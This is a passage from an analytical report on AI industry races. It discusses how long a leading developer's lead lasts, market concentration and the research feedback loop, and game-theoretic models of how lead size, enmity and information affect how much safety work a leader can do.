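An outside evaluator with access to several companies could compare their internal models directly. Companies will sometimes grant deep access, as Anthropic did for METR's investigation. thezvi notes that including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 times to 1.9. But METR examined only one company, and Anthropic redacted the public report's analysis of what might hold progress back. OpenAI could learn roughly how fast Anthropic was moving from the public report, but much less about whether that speed would last.

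Uncertainty about the size of a lead matters because leads are so short. A company that believes it is four months ahead might stop for three and keep one in reserve. If a rival has an unreleased model that makes the real lead only two months, the company will restart a month behind. Stopping for only one month would avoid this, but if the first estimate was right, the company would give up two of the three months of safety work it had planned.

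## Whether AI development will concentrate in one firm

A lead of a few weeks or months leaves little time for a late safety push. A developer far ahead of all its rivals would have much more time. Several features of the industry could allow one developer to pull that far ahead, but others help rivals catch up and have so far kept leads short.

A lasting lead is different from a monopoly. One company could sell most of the world's AI while a rival with few customers was only three months behind. Market concentration matters for a late safety push only if it lengthens the leader's lead in capability.

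### Fixed costs

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving each of 100 million customers costs $10 a year. One company can serve them all for $2 billion in the first year. Two companies that each train a model and serve half the customers spend a total of $3 billion. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several can.

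Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable foundation models (large models that customers can adapt to many uses) tend towards natural monopoly. At the time, GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. By the time they revised the paper a year later, 14 companies had built models that surpassed the original GPT-4. The revised version, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), describes fierce competition and prices that barely covered the cost of running the models. It also notes that xAI reached third place on a popular ranking 17 months after it was founded.

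Korinek and Vipra kept their argument about fixed costs, though. They cite an estimate that spending on computing power for leading models had roughly tripled every year. Each increase reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. The market is also growing, and they leave open whether it or the spending will grow faster.

Cost is only one condition for a natural monopoly. In *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024) also consider whether the products are alike. If customers want different things, two developers can survive even where one could supply the whole market more cheaply. The split between mathematics and software engineering on Epoch's index suggests that current models differ somewhat.

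### Chips, revenue and users

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report on whether early AI leads will last, gives a range of 15 months to five and a half years for data centre projects. A follower that learns a new training method within weeks may therefore wait more than a year for the chips to use it at the leader's scale.

Renting a data centre is quicker than building one, for companies that can afford it. Anthropic reportedly pays xAI $15 billion a year to rent its data centre, about a quarter of Anthropic's estimated revenue of $60 billion. Revenue can lengthen a lead because a better model brings in more money, which pays for more computing power and a still better model, whereas chips alone did much less for xAI.

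However, a leader can reinvest only what it has left after paying its costs. Sytsma puts worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at about $103 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or about $410 billion a year. The Silicon Continent commentary *Three theses on AI value capture* predicts that competition between developers will stay intense and that most of the gains will go to hardware suppliers and businesses that use the models. If so, a leader will have less money for research than its sales suggest.

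Large technology companies can also favour their own products. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Corrigan (2025) wants policymakers to keep the market open to new firms and warns that incumbents could stifle competition through their control of computing power, data, models and distribution. This is more a reason to expect a few large winners than a single one, since several companies hold these advantages. Google has most of them but still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic for much of 2026.

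Users may also help a leader, because their conversations provide training data that can improve the model and attract more users. In the model in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), the outcome depends on how much new data a developer gains from use and how fast old data lose their value. The market tips towards monopoly if the gain is large enough. The paper argues that human feedback and synthetic data (data that AI systems generate) are pushing the industry in that direction.

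Goldstein and Salib argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that user data have become less important. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. This mainly requires engineers who can build good practice environments. Goldstein and Salib's argument is strongest where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and programming is very important for automating AI research. Users may still teach a developer more about tasks that only a person can judge. Even there, if additional data quickly become less useful, each new user may help the follower more than the leader.

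### How followers catch up

Knowledge spreads between firms when researchers publish their ideas or change employers. Even the news that an approach works can save a rival months of trying others. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and about four months later DeepSeek published a comparable model and described its method. But hiring can also strengthen the leader. Korinek and Vipra point out that researchers like to work with plenty of computing power and good colleagues, so a new company has to pay them extra to move.

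A follower can also train on a rival's outputs, a form of distillation. It sends the rival's model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. This works only with models the follower can use, not those the rival keeps internal, and the rival can block accounts it catches doing this.

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets all of its abilities at once. If security is poor, an unreleased model is as easy to steal as a released one. But the thief still lacks the staff and chips to build the next model. Open-weight releases make theft unnecessary, because anyone with enough hardware can start from the published model and spend their money on improving it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares the market that will result to the electricity grid, with several providers and low, almost uniform prices.

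Goldstein and Salib argue that although the best model is enormously expensive to train, an equally good one is cheap six months later. Better methods account for only part of that fall in cost. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimate, matching a $1 billion training run would still cost about $600 million after six months and $350 million after a year. The rest has to come from cheaper chips, copying, or accepting a somewhat weaker model.

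Their conclusion is mainly about prices and customer choice. It would still hold if one developer kept a six-month lead permanently, and six months is well within the range Greenblatt allows for Plan C.

Customers can limit a leader's power by buying from several suppliers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a business that adapts one developer's model and gets better at this with practice. If the business can reuse that experience with a competing model, the first developer will find it harder to keep that business as a customer.

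Prices so far look like those of a competitive market. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) reports that the OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly by half each year. Customers' bills may still rise, because AI agents process far more text for each task.

### What hard disks suggest about leaders and challengers

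A leader may also have less reason to innovate than its challengers. The economist Jennifer Reinganum argued in 1983 that a leader that invents something better mostly replaces its own sales, while a challenger takes sales from others. Josh Lerner found some support for this in 1997 among hard disk makers, where companies behind the leader tended to innovate more. These companies could win customers from their rivals by offering the densest storage.

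Suppose the leader earns $60 million a year, a challenger earns $10 million, and whoever makes the next invention will earn $100 million. If the leader expects to keep its $60 million without inventing, it has less incentive to invent than the challenger, because it would gain $40 million and the challenger would gain $90 million. But if the leader expects that the challenger will otherwise invent first and reduce the leader's earnings to $10 million, the leader also stands to gain $90 million by inventing.

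Hard disks also gave Clayton Christensen much of the evidence for his theory of disruption. According to You On AI Field Guide's *The Innovator's Dilemma*, the theory holds that established companies almost always win when competing to improve a product for existing customers, but lose to products that their best customers consider inferior, as happened with 5.25-inch disk drives. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are mostly competing to improve the same kind of product, so the theory favours the companies already in front. Cheap open-weight models look more like the 5.25-inch drives. A Smart Bear rejects the comparison altogether, arguing that start-ups lack their usual advantages over large companies in AI.

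Another difference is that AI developers use their models for research, whereas a denser disk did little to help its maker design the next one. Epoch's data do not settle whether leaders or challengers innovate more. Between February 2024 and June 2026, about nine of some 17 record models came from companies that were not in first place at the time, but several challengers produced those nine, while a single leader at a time produced the rest.

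### The research feedback loop

Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best internal models uses them to build the next ones faster. They think this could keep widening the developer's lead, as long as progress does not become harder too quickly. Whether the lead widens depends on how one measures it.

Take two developers three months apart, and measure capability in months of progress at the leader's initial speed. Each developer's research speed is 1 + 0.1C, where C is its capability and the leader starts at zero. After ten months' worth of progress, the leader's research is twice as fast as at the start. Without imitation, the follower does everything the leader did, exactly three months later. The lag stays at three months, but the leader covers more ground in each three months as it speeds up. After t months, the gap in capability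 is

10 × (1 − e^(−0.3)) × e^(0.1t).

If the follower also copies a share c of the remaining gap each month, the gap grows at a rate of 0.1 − c a month, so it widens if c is below 10% and narrows if c is above 10%. In the table, the lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's present capability.

| Share of gap copied each month | Gap at start | Gap after 1 year | Gap after 2 years | Lag after 1 year | Lag after 2 years |
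|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 8.6 | 28.6 | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 5% | 2.6 | 4.7 | 8.6 | 1.5 months | 0.8 months |
| 15% | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 months | 0.1 months |

With 5% copying, the gap more than triples in two years while the lag falls from three months to less than one. The lag matters more for a late push, because if the leader stops completely and nobody copies, the follower catches up after three months, however wide the gap has become.

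The lag grows only if the follower is slower than the leader was at the same capability, for example because it has fewer chips. A follower that is a fifth slower takes 15 months to cover ground that took the leader 12, so a three-month lag becomes six months. The research loop could widen the lag indirectly if the leader used its better models to win most of the revenue and then bought most of the chips. If a wide gap gave the leader what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, the leader could also stop the follower.

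### When an early advantage would last

Sytsma combines these loops in a model of two competing economies in which AGI can replace human labour. He follows the gaps between them in technology (x), deployment (z, how widely each uses AI) and hardware. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has faded, the first two gaps change each year by

change in x = a·x + β·z
change in z = ρ·x + b·z.

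Here a and b are negative if the gaps tend to close by themselves, β is the strength of learning from use, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases use. Even if both gaps tend to close by themselves, they will widen together if βρ is greater than ab. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and b are both −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.9, so ab is 0.04 and βρ is 0.81, and the lead grows although ideas spread quickly. In another, ab is about 0.06 and βρ is 0.005, and the lead disappears.

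Scarce hardware slows the leader's deployment but can also protect its position. The leader spends its higher income on chips, which allow it to use more AI and learn from that use. A follower with less income cannot buy enough chips to keep up.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different parameter values. The economies converged in about a fifth of them. In about half (2,024), the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The technology gap reinforced itself (a was positive) in 96% of these extreme cases. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for another 80 cases, and the loop between use and technology alone accounted for only two.

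These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so the technology gap reinforced itself in about five-eighths of the runs by assumption. Staff and customers also move more easily between two companies in one country than between two rival economies, which should make a company's lead easier to erode. The comparison between mechanisms is more useful than the totals. In this model, revenue and users rarely produced an overwhelming lead without the research loop, and the leads they did produce were easier to stop. When the follower imposed medium-strength restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware after its income fell to a fifth of the leader's, it avoided the 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases without the research loop and in 6% of those with it.

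### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

To set the top of the range for a, Sytsma uses a formula for how much of a research speed-up survives imitation:

a ≈ θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4.

Here m is the speed-up, and 1.4 is the recent yearly growth rate of AI software progress, equivalent to a doubling every six months. Sytsma assumes that half of this progress matters for the quality of the technology (s = 0.5) and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as an advantage over the follower (θ = 0.25). Putting METR's estimate for Anthropic and its lower and upper limits into the formula roughly indicates the loop's present strength.

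| Research speed-up (m) | Yearly growth rate of the gap (a) | Time for the gap to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's lower limit) | 0.05 | 13 years |
| 2 (METR's estimate) | 0.18 | 4 years |
| 3 (METR's upper limit) | 0.35 | 2 years |
| 4 (Sytsma's midpoint) | 0.53 | 16 months |

METR's figure fits Sytsma's formula only loosely, because the figure is for capabilities as a whole and the formula is for software. If the result is taken at face value, the loop is already strong enough to widen a lead, but slowly for an industry where the leader often changes within three months. The formula also assumes that only the leader's research speeds up. If OpenAI's research has accelerated as much as Anthropic's, the loop doesn't lengthen either company's lead, measured in months.

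The leader changed in September and again in November 2026, which also suggests that no company has yet pulled away. Anthropic's wider lead in points in November is only weak evidence to the contrary, because a gap in points can widen just from everyone speeding up. Better evidence of a strong loop would be one company staying in front while its lead in months grew from one model to the next. That could happen in internal models before released ones, since a developer can use a new model for research as soon as it works.

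## How rivals and the size of the lead affect safety in one-shot race models

When several companies are this close together, how careful the leader can be depends on what the next company would do. Researchers study this with race models, in which developers trade safety against speed. The simplest are one-shot models, where each developer chooses once and cannot react to the others' choices.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

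Several later papers build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does not, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone.

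A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and avoids disaster, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, how much a team dislikes losing to a rival. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Companies can have high enmity without any hostility if the winner would take the whole market. Enmity is low if the losers would still have a good business.

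Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap D. If the leader chooses s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Its payoff would then be just under s − D, compared with (1 − e)s if it stayed behind. Overtaking does not pay if

s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, capped at 1. It can be completely safe only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives s = 0.2 and an 80% risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 gives s = 1 and no risk.

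In the first of these cases, both teams would be better off if both were completely safe. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.2, and the second team would get 0.5 instead of 0.1. But the second team could then win by lowering its safety to just under 0.9, and the leader could retake first place with a small cut. These cuts continue until the leader's safety is 0.2 and the second team's is 0.1, when the second team gains nothing by cutting further. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, but a large enough lead removes it.

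### What the result means in months

A team's score is c − s, so going from no safety to complete safety lowers its score by one unit of capability. That unit corresponds to the whole safety tax in the discussion of the late push. If the tax is 12 months and the lead is four months, D is 4/12, or one third. The leader can then do (lead ÷ e) months of safety work, up to the full 12.

| Lead | Safety work if e = 1 | Safety work if e = 0.5 | Safety work if e = 0.25 |
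|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |

When enmity is e = 1, the leader spends exactly its lead on safety, as in the simple arithmetic that assumes followers continue at full speed. When enmity is lower, the leader spends longer, because the second team also spends time on safety. With e = 0.5 and a four-month lead, the leader does eight months of safety work and the second team does four. Lowering enmity can therefore improve safety as much as lengthening the lead.

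One way to lower it is to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Each firm then has less to lose by coming second, because the winner keeps less. Suppose the gap is again 0.1, enmity is 0.5, and each firm values a donated dollar at 60 cents. If every firm pledges 87% of the prize, complete safety becomes worthwhile for the leader. Its payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.65, and the second team's rises from 0.1 to 0.59.

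Bova and colleagues find that firms often have more reason to sign such a promise late, when they know who is ahead, than early. The weak point is enforcement, because a winner with a windfall on this scale might be powerful enough to break its promise. Rivals who expect that will race as they would have without the promise.

### More teams

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. When µ is 1, the average gap between the top two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). When enmity, e, is also 1, the leader's safety equals the gap, so the average risk of disaster is n/(n + 1). The last column uses their formula for lower enmity.

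| Number of teams | Average gap | Risk if e = 1 | Risk if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 91% | 82% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because they make it more likely that one is close behind the leader. Once the capabilities are known, the leader's choice depends only on the gap between the top two, so a new team that ends up third or lower does not change it. Of the eight developers in Epoch's September data, only OpenAI, less than a month behind Anthropic, would have limited how careful Anthropic could be.

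The averages also depend on the assumption that AI developers' capabilities are drawn independently at random. In practice, copying and hiring keep capabilities closer together than independent draws would, while unequal access to chips pushes them further apart. The table is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is high, teams tend to be far apart in capability and a team gains little by skimping on safety. With public information, doubling µ lowers the risk by exactly as much as halving e.

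### Whether it helps to know how far ahead one is

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. In the first, no team knows any capability, including its own. In the second, which they call private information, each team knows only its own. In the third, public information, everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these risks for two teams:

| µ | e | No information | Private information | Public information |
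|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest because each team expects an even race and does not know whether cutting corners would change the result. With private information, a team's safety rises with its own capability, so the danger is a weak winner, and the winner is weak only if every team is. With public information, the danger is a close race, which can happen even between two strong teams. Public information is therefore more dangerous than private information when µ is high.

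The paper's abstract says that danger increases the more teams know about one another. The third row of the table is an exception, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the text that public information can be safer when µ and e are low. With private information, adding teams can also lower the risk rather than raise it. At e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

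AI developers fall somewhere between the private-information and public-information cases, because they can test their rivals' released models but not their internal ones. If public information always made a race more dangerous, an outside evaluator who compared internal models could increase the danger by revealing that two companies were level.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this depends on how much luck there is in the race. In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. They replace this rule with a probability. If two countries have performance levels k₁ and k₂ (capability minus safety), the first wins with probability

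e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race. With an advantage of 0.1, a country wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to win them. Countries that learn they are far apart compete less, but those that learn they are close together cut their precautions drastically. In simulations with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

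Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with historical cases. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, hoping the United States would accept that it was behind. American officials could not check the claims, believed they were losing and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, by contrast, publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States sped up in response. These cases make the mechanism plausible but hardly test it, because there is only one for each combination of gap and information, and each has other possible explanations.

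How decisive the race is near the end matters most for a late push. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on several sides were still publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and it spent heavily on speed. If AI follows the same pattern, a close rival will be most dangerous in the last months, and learning about one will do the most harm then.

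That is a reason for an evaluator to be careful about what it publishes, but not to withhold information from everyone. A leader that is well ahead can slow down safely only if it knows it is well ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that when developers can respond to one another repeatedly, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

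In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's precautions matter. A follower with a powerful system of its own could cause a disaster too, before or after the leader finishes. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety be a weighted average,

γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety),

with γ between 0.5 and 1. If the winner is completely safe, the loser's safety is 0.5 and both count equally, overall safety is only 0.75.

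The countries also respond by taking fewer precautions, which adds to the risk. Each country's precautions still slow it down just as much, but they now prevent only part of the danger. The loser is also more likely to be the weaker country, which has more reason to cut corners. In the simulations, risk rises steadily as the loser's share grows. A long lead is therefore less useful when followers are already strong enough to be dangerous, as they would be in a late push if several companies were only months apart.

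### More firms and a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of doom, a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value for anyone.

When the same industry resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom. Extra firms matter here because they change how the whole industry divides its resources, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* extra teams matter because they narrow the gap between the leading teams. Both models imply that a field with fewer competitors would usually be safer. The report later considers what this means for mergers.

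Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI only when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. An invented example, simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely and nothing to the others, and every firm loses 200 if doom occurs.

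| | Risk of doom 20% | Risk of doom 60% |
|---|---|---|
| A firm wins the race | +40 | −80 |
| A rival wins the race | −40 | −120 |
| Nobody builds AGI | 0 | 0 |

At a 60% risk, every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm's payoff is −80 if it wins and −120 if it loses, so it keeps racing. A firm with no rivals would stop. The harm from doom is the same in the first two rows, so it cancels out when they are compared, and the difference is 40 however terrible doom is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model about the timing of AGI investments. The cancellation is exact only if the risk is the same whoever wins. A firm that is more careful than its rivals has another reason to win, and many safety-minded developers use this argument to justify racing.

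UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's authors work, suggests this may explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for stricter rules while still investing billions. None of them can escape the pressure alone, but a rule that binds all of them would remove it.

Giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical size, because firms then put enough of the extra resources into safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are more firms than that. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk of doom in a concentrated industry. The paper does not establish whether the present industry is above or below the critical size, which depends on how likely doom is and how much AGI would be worth.

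### Promising to be careful

According to UChicago Harris, a firm can sometimes gain by committing to slower and safer development, because its competitors then slow down too. Under the payoffs in *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader can also gain from such a commitment if it makes it before anyone else chooses and cannot take it back. The model seems to suggest otherwise because a leader that chooses more safety than D/e loses the race.

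In a race between two teams with a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, if the leader commits to complete safety, the second team wins with a safety level just under 0.9. The risk of disaster falls from 80% to about 10%, and the leader's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.45 even though it loses the race. With enmity of 0.9, the leader's payoff would fall from 0.11 to 0.09, so it would not make the commitment.

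A third team can undo the benefit. If it is only 0.1 behind the second, the second can again manage a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk returns to 80%. In August 2026, OpenAI was 0.7 months behind Anthropic on Epoch's index and 3.7 months ahead of Moonshot. With a 12-month safety tax and enmity of 0.5, Anthropic could have done 1.4 months of safety work while racing OpenAI. If Anthropic had dropped out, OpenAI could have done 7.4 months. That is a large gain in safety, but Anthropic would have had to accept second place and trust OpenAI to use the extra time for safety.

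### How far the assumptions hold

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that an AI built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The model's results depend heavily on this strong assumption, because it makes the second team afraid to overtake. If skipping precautions instead brings only a 30% risk of disaster, a winner that skips them gets an expected payoff of 0.7, while at e = 0.5 a loser gets at most 0.5, so the second team will overtake whenever it can. With a four-month lead and a 12-month safety tax, the leader can then do four months of safety work instead of eight, and the second team does none.

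The risk of disaster is lower in this version (20% instead of 33%) because AI is less dangerous. But the second team bases its choice on the risk it believes in. If carelessness really is fatal and the second team thinks the risk is 30%, the leader is still limited to four months and the true risk is 67%. One sceptical follower is enough to keep a leader from doing more safety work than its lead allows. This may be the model's most important lesson for a late push, since AI developers disagree widely about the danger.

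Safety work may also have diminishing returns, in which case a short lead helps more than the original model implies, but removing the danger takes a longer one. Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster rises with the square root of the time spent on safety, so that a quarter of the work gives half of the safety. At e = 0.5 and a tax of 12 months, a one-month lead then gives the leader a 33% chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 17% in the original model. A six-month lead gives 82% instead of 100%, and complete safety requires a nine-month lead.

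A larger lead may not always be safer, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models countries that can deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use the technology unless it catches up. But when enmity is high, a wider gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this research. A capable follower that fears domination may gamble on an unsafe system because it has little chance of winning otherwise. In *Racing to the Precipice*, such a gamble cannot benefit the follower, because enmity never exceeds 1 and a follower never prefers a disaster to its rival's success.

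Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result on fragmentation depends on a fixed pool of resources. This condition fits a merger or a break-up, which redistributes the same staff and chips. A new company that raises its own money adds to the pool, so its arrival increases both the number of firms and the total resources. The number of firms is also a crude measure of competition when two of them are well ahead of the rest.

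Enmity is the hardest quantity to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far been able to tolerate losing first place for a few months. But if the research feedback loop made the next lead permanent, a company that fell behind could lose nearly everything. Enmity would then be highest just before the most dangerous systems are built, when the leader most needs it to be low.

Finally, in practice the leading developer can slow down for a month, check whether anyone is catching up, and speed up again. A follower who expects this may behave differently from the start.

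## When a leader gains by waiting in races that unfold over time

Economists first studied races that unfold over time as contests for patents. Firms spend money on research for months or years with some idea of how far their rivals have got, and the first to finish takes most of the reward. The leader in such a race can sometimes slow down without being overtaken because its rivals have given up. Whether that could happen in AI depends on why the rivals give up.

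### Why a follower drops out of a patent race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) first consider two firms that pay the same monthly cost for research. One firm starts slightly before the other, and the more experience a firm has, the better its chance of making the discovery in any given month. A firm working alone can expect a profit, but if both firms carry on until one succeeds, both can expect a loss.

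The second firm then gives up at once, even if it is only a day behind and has almost the same chance of winning. If both kept going, the first firm would be first to gain enough experience to expect a profit from continuing, even against a rival. From then on it would never quit, and the second firm, still expecting a loss, would have to drop out. Both firms can work this out at the start, so the second firm saves its money. The paper calls this ε-preemption, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

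The argument fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader, which means overtaking it in accumulated progress. If the research has two stages, a follower that finishes the first stage early by luck becomes the favourite and may drive the former leader out. A follower might also leapfrog by working unobserved, because the leader cannot respond in time if it learns of the sprint only afterwards.

Fudenberg and colleagues model the second possibility as a race in steps. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost, and it sees its rival's choice only in the next period. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 20. A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then takes one step at a time, as a monopolist would.

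A lead of one step is less secure. If the leader has one step to go and takes it cheaply, a follower with two steps to go can sprint by taking both at once, finish in the same period and have an even chance of the patent. If the leader always guarded against this by taking two steps, the follower would drop out and the leader would be wasting money. In equilibrium, both firms therefore randomize. The leader takes the cheap step 40% of the time, and the follower drops out 70% of the time and sprints otherwise. If the firms are level this close to the finish, both go at full speed.

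If firms learn of each other's progress twice as often, a lead half as long is enough to make the follower quit. A leader can therefore slow down when its lead is longer than the distance a rival could cover before the leader noticed.

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers found that the winner often behaves exactly as it would without a rival, and that competition affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. When they added uncertainty about research in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader worked harder than the follower, and both worked harder as the gap narrowed. In that model, two AI developers a few weeks apart should be working about as hard as they ever will.

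However, AI developers do not usually quit when they fall behind. Google, for example, kept going and led one of the main indexes by early November 2026. Unlike the runner-up in a patent race, who gets nothing, an AI developer in second place still attracts customers and investment. A leading developer that slows down therefore has to expect rivals to catch up.

### What changes when research endangers every firm

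In a patent race, a firm that goes too fast loses money. When research can cause a catastrophe, a firm's speed also endangers its rivals, even those that drop out. A leader that slows down makes both itself and its rivals safer, whether or not they do anything in return.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, studies two firms that cannot restart once they stop. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If neither can immediately see whether the other has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

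A leader that slows down late for safety intends to speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), by the same two economists, lets firms slow down, stop and resume whenever they like. Each of two firms chooses a speed between zero (a full pause) and one (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between zero and one. Pacing means advancing at speed g to stay exactly on the threshold.

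There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard that stays the same or rises with distance from the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. This is a state hazard, so a firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up.

Until a disaster, each firm earns profits at the rate

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

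A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance equally. They discount future profits at rate r, and development costs nothing.

### When racing and pacing are equilibria

Fudenberg and Koh look mainly for Markov perfect equilibria. In these, each firm follows a rule that sets its speed based only on the current position, meaning the two firms' capabilities and the threshold. Neither firm can gain by changing its rule from any position, even one that the race never reaches. This rules out threats that a firm would not want to carry out.

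Two pairs of rules matter most. Under the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader chooses whether and when to let it catch up. Once the firms are level, they pace if they are on the threshold, pause until safety arrives if they are a little above it, and race if they are far above it.

Which profile is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. The actual hazard may rise throughout a race, so no single figure describes it. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing forever, starting from the threshold, worth exactly as much as it is with the actual one. If R is the value of racing forever, per unit of initial profit, then

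effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β).

| Effective hazard | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Equilibrium | Lasting joint pacing fails |
| From there up to (1 − g)α | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The two cutoffs come from comparing the extra growth from racing with the extra danger. Racing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If this gain exceeds the effective hazard, both firms are better off racing, and either would abandon a pact to pace.

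The second cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever the leader does. The rival's progress harms the leader equally whether or not the leader slows down, so β drops out of the comparison. Slowing down reduces the leader's growth by (1 − g)α, so the leader chooses to slow down only if the effective hazard is higher than that.

Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer joint pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. This region is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists because each firm is hurt by its rival's progress. The more customers a firm loses when its rival improves, the more often safety depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

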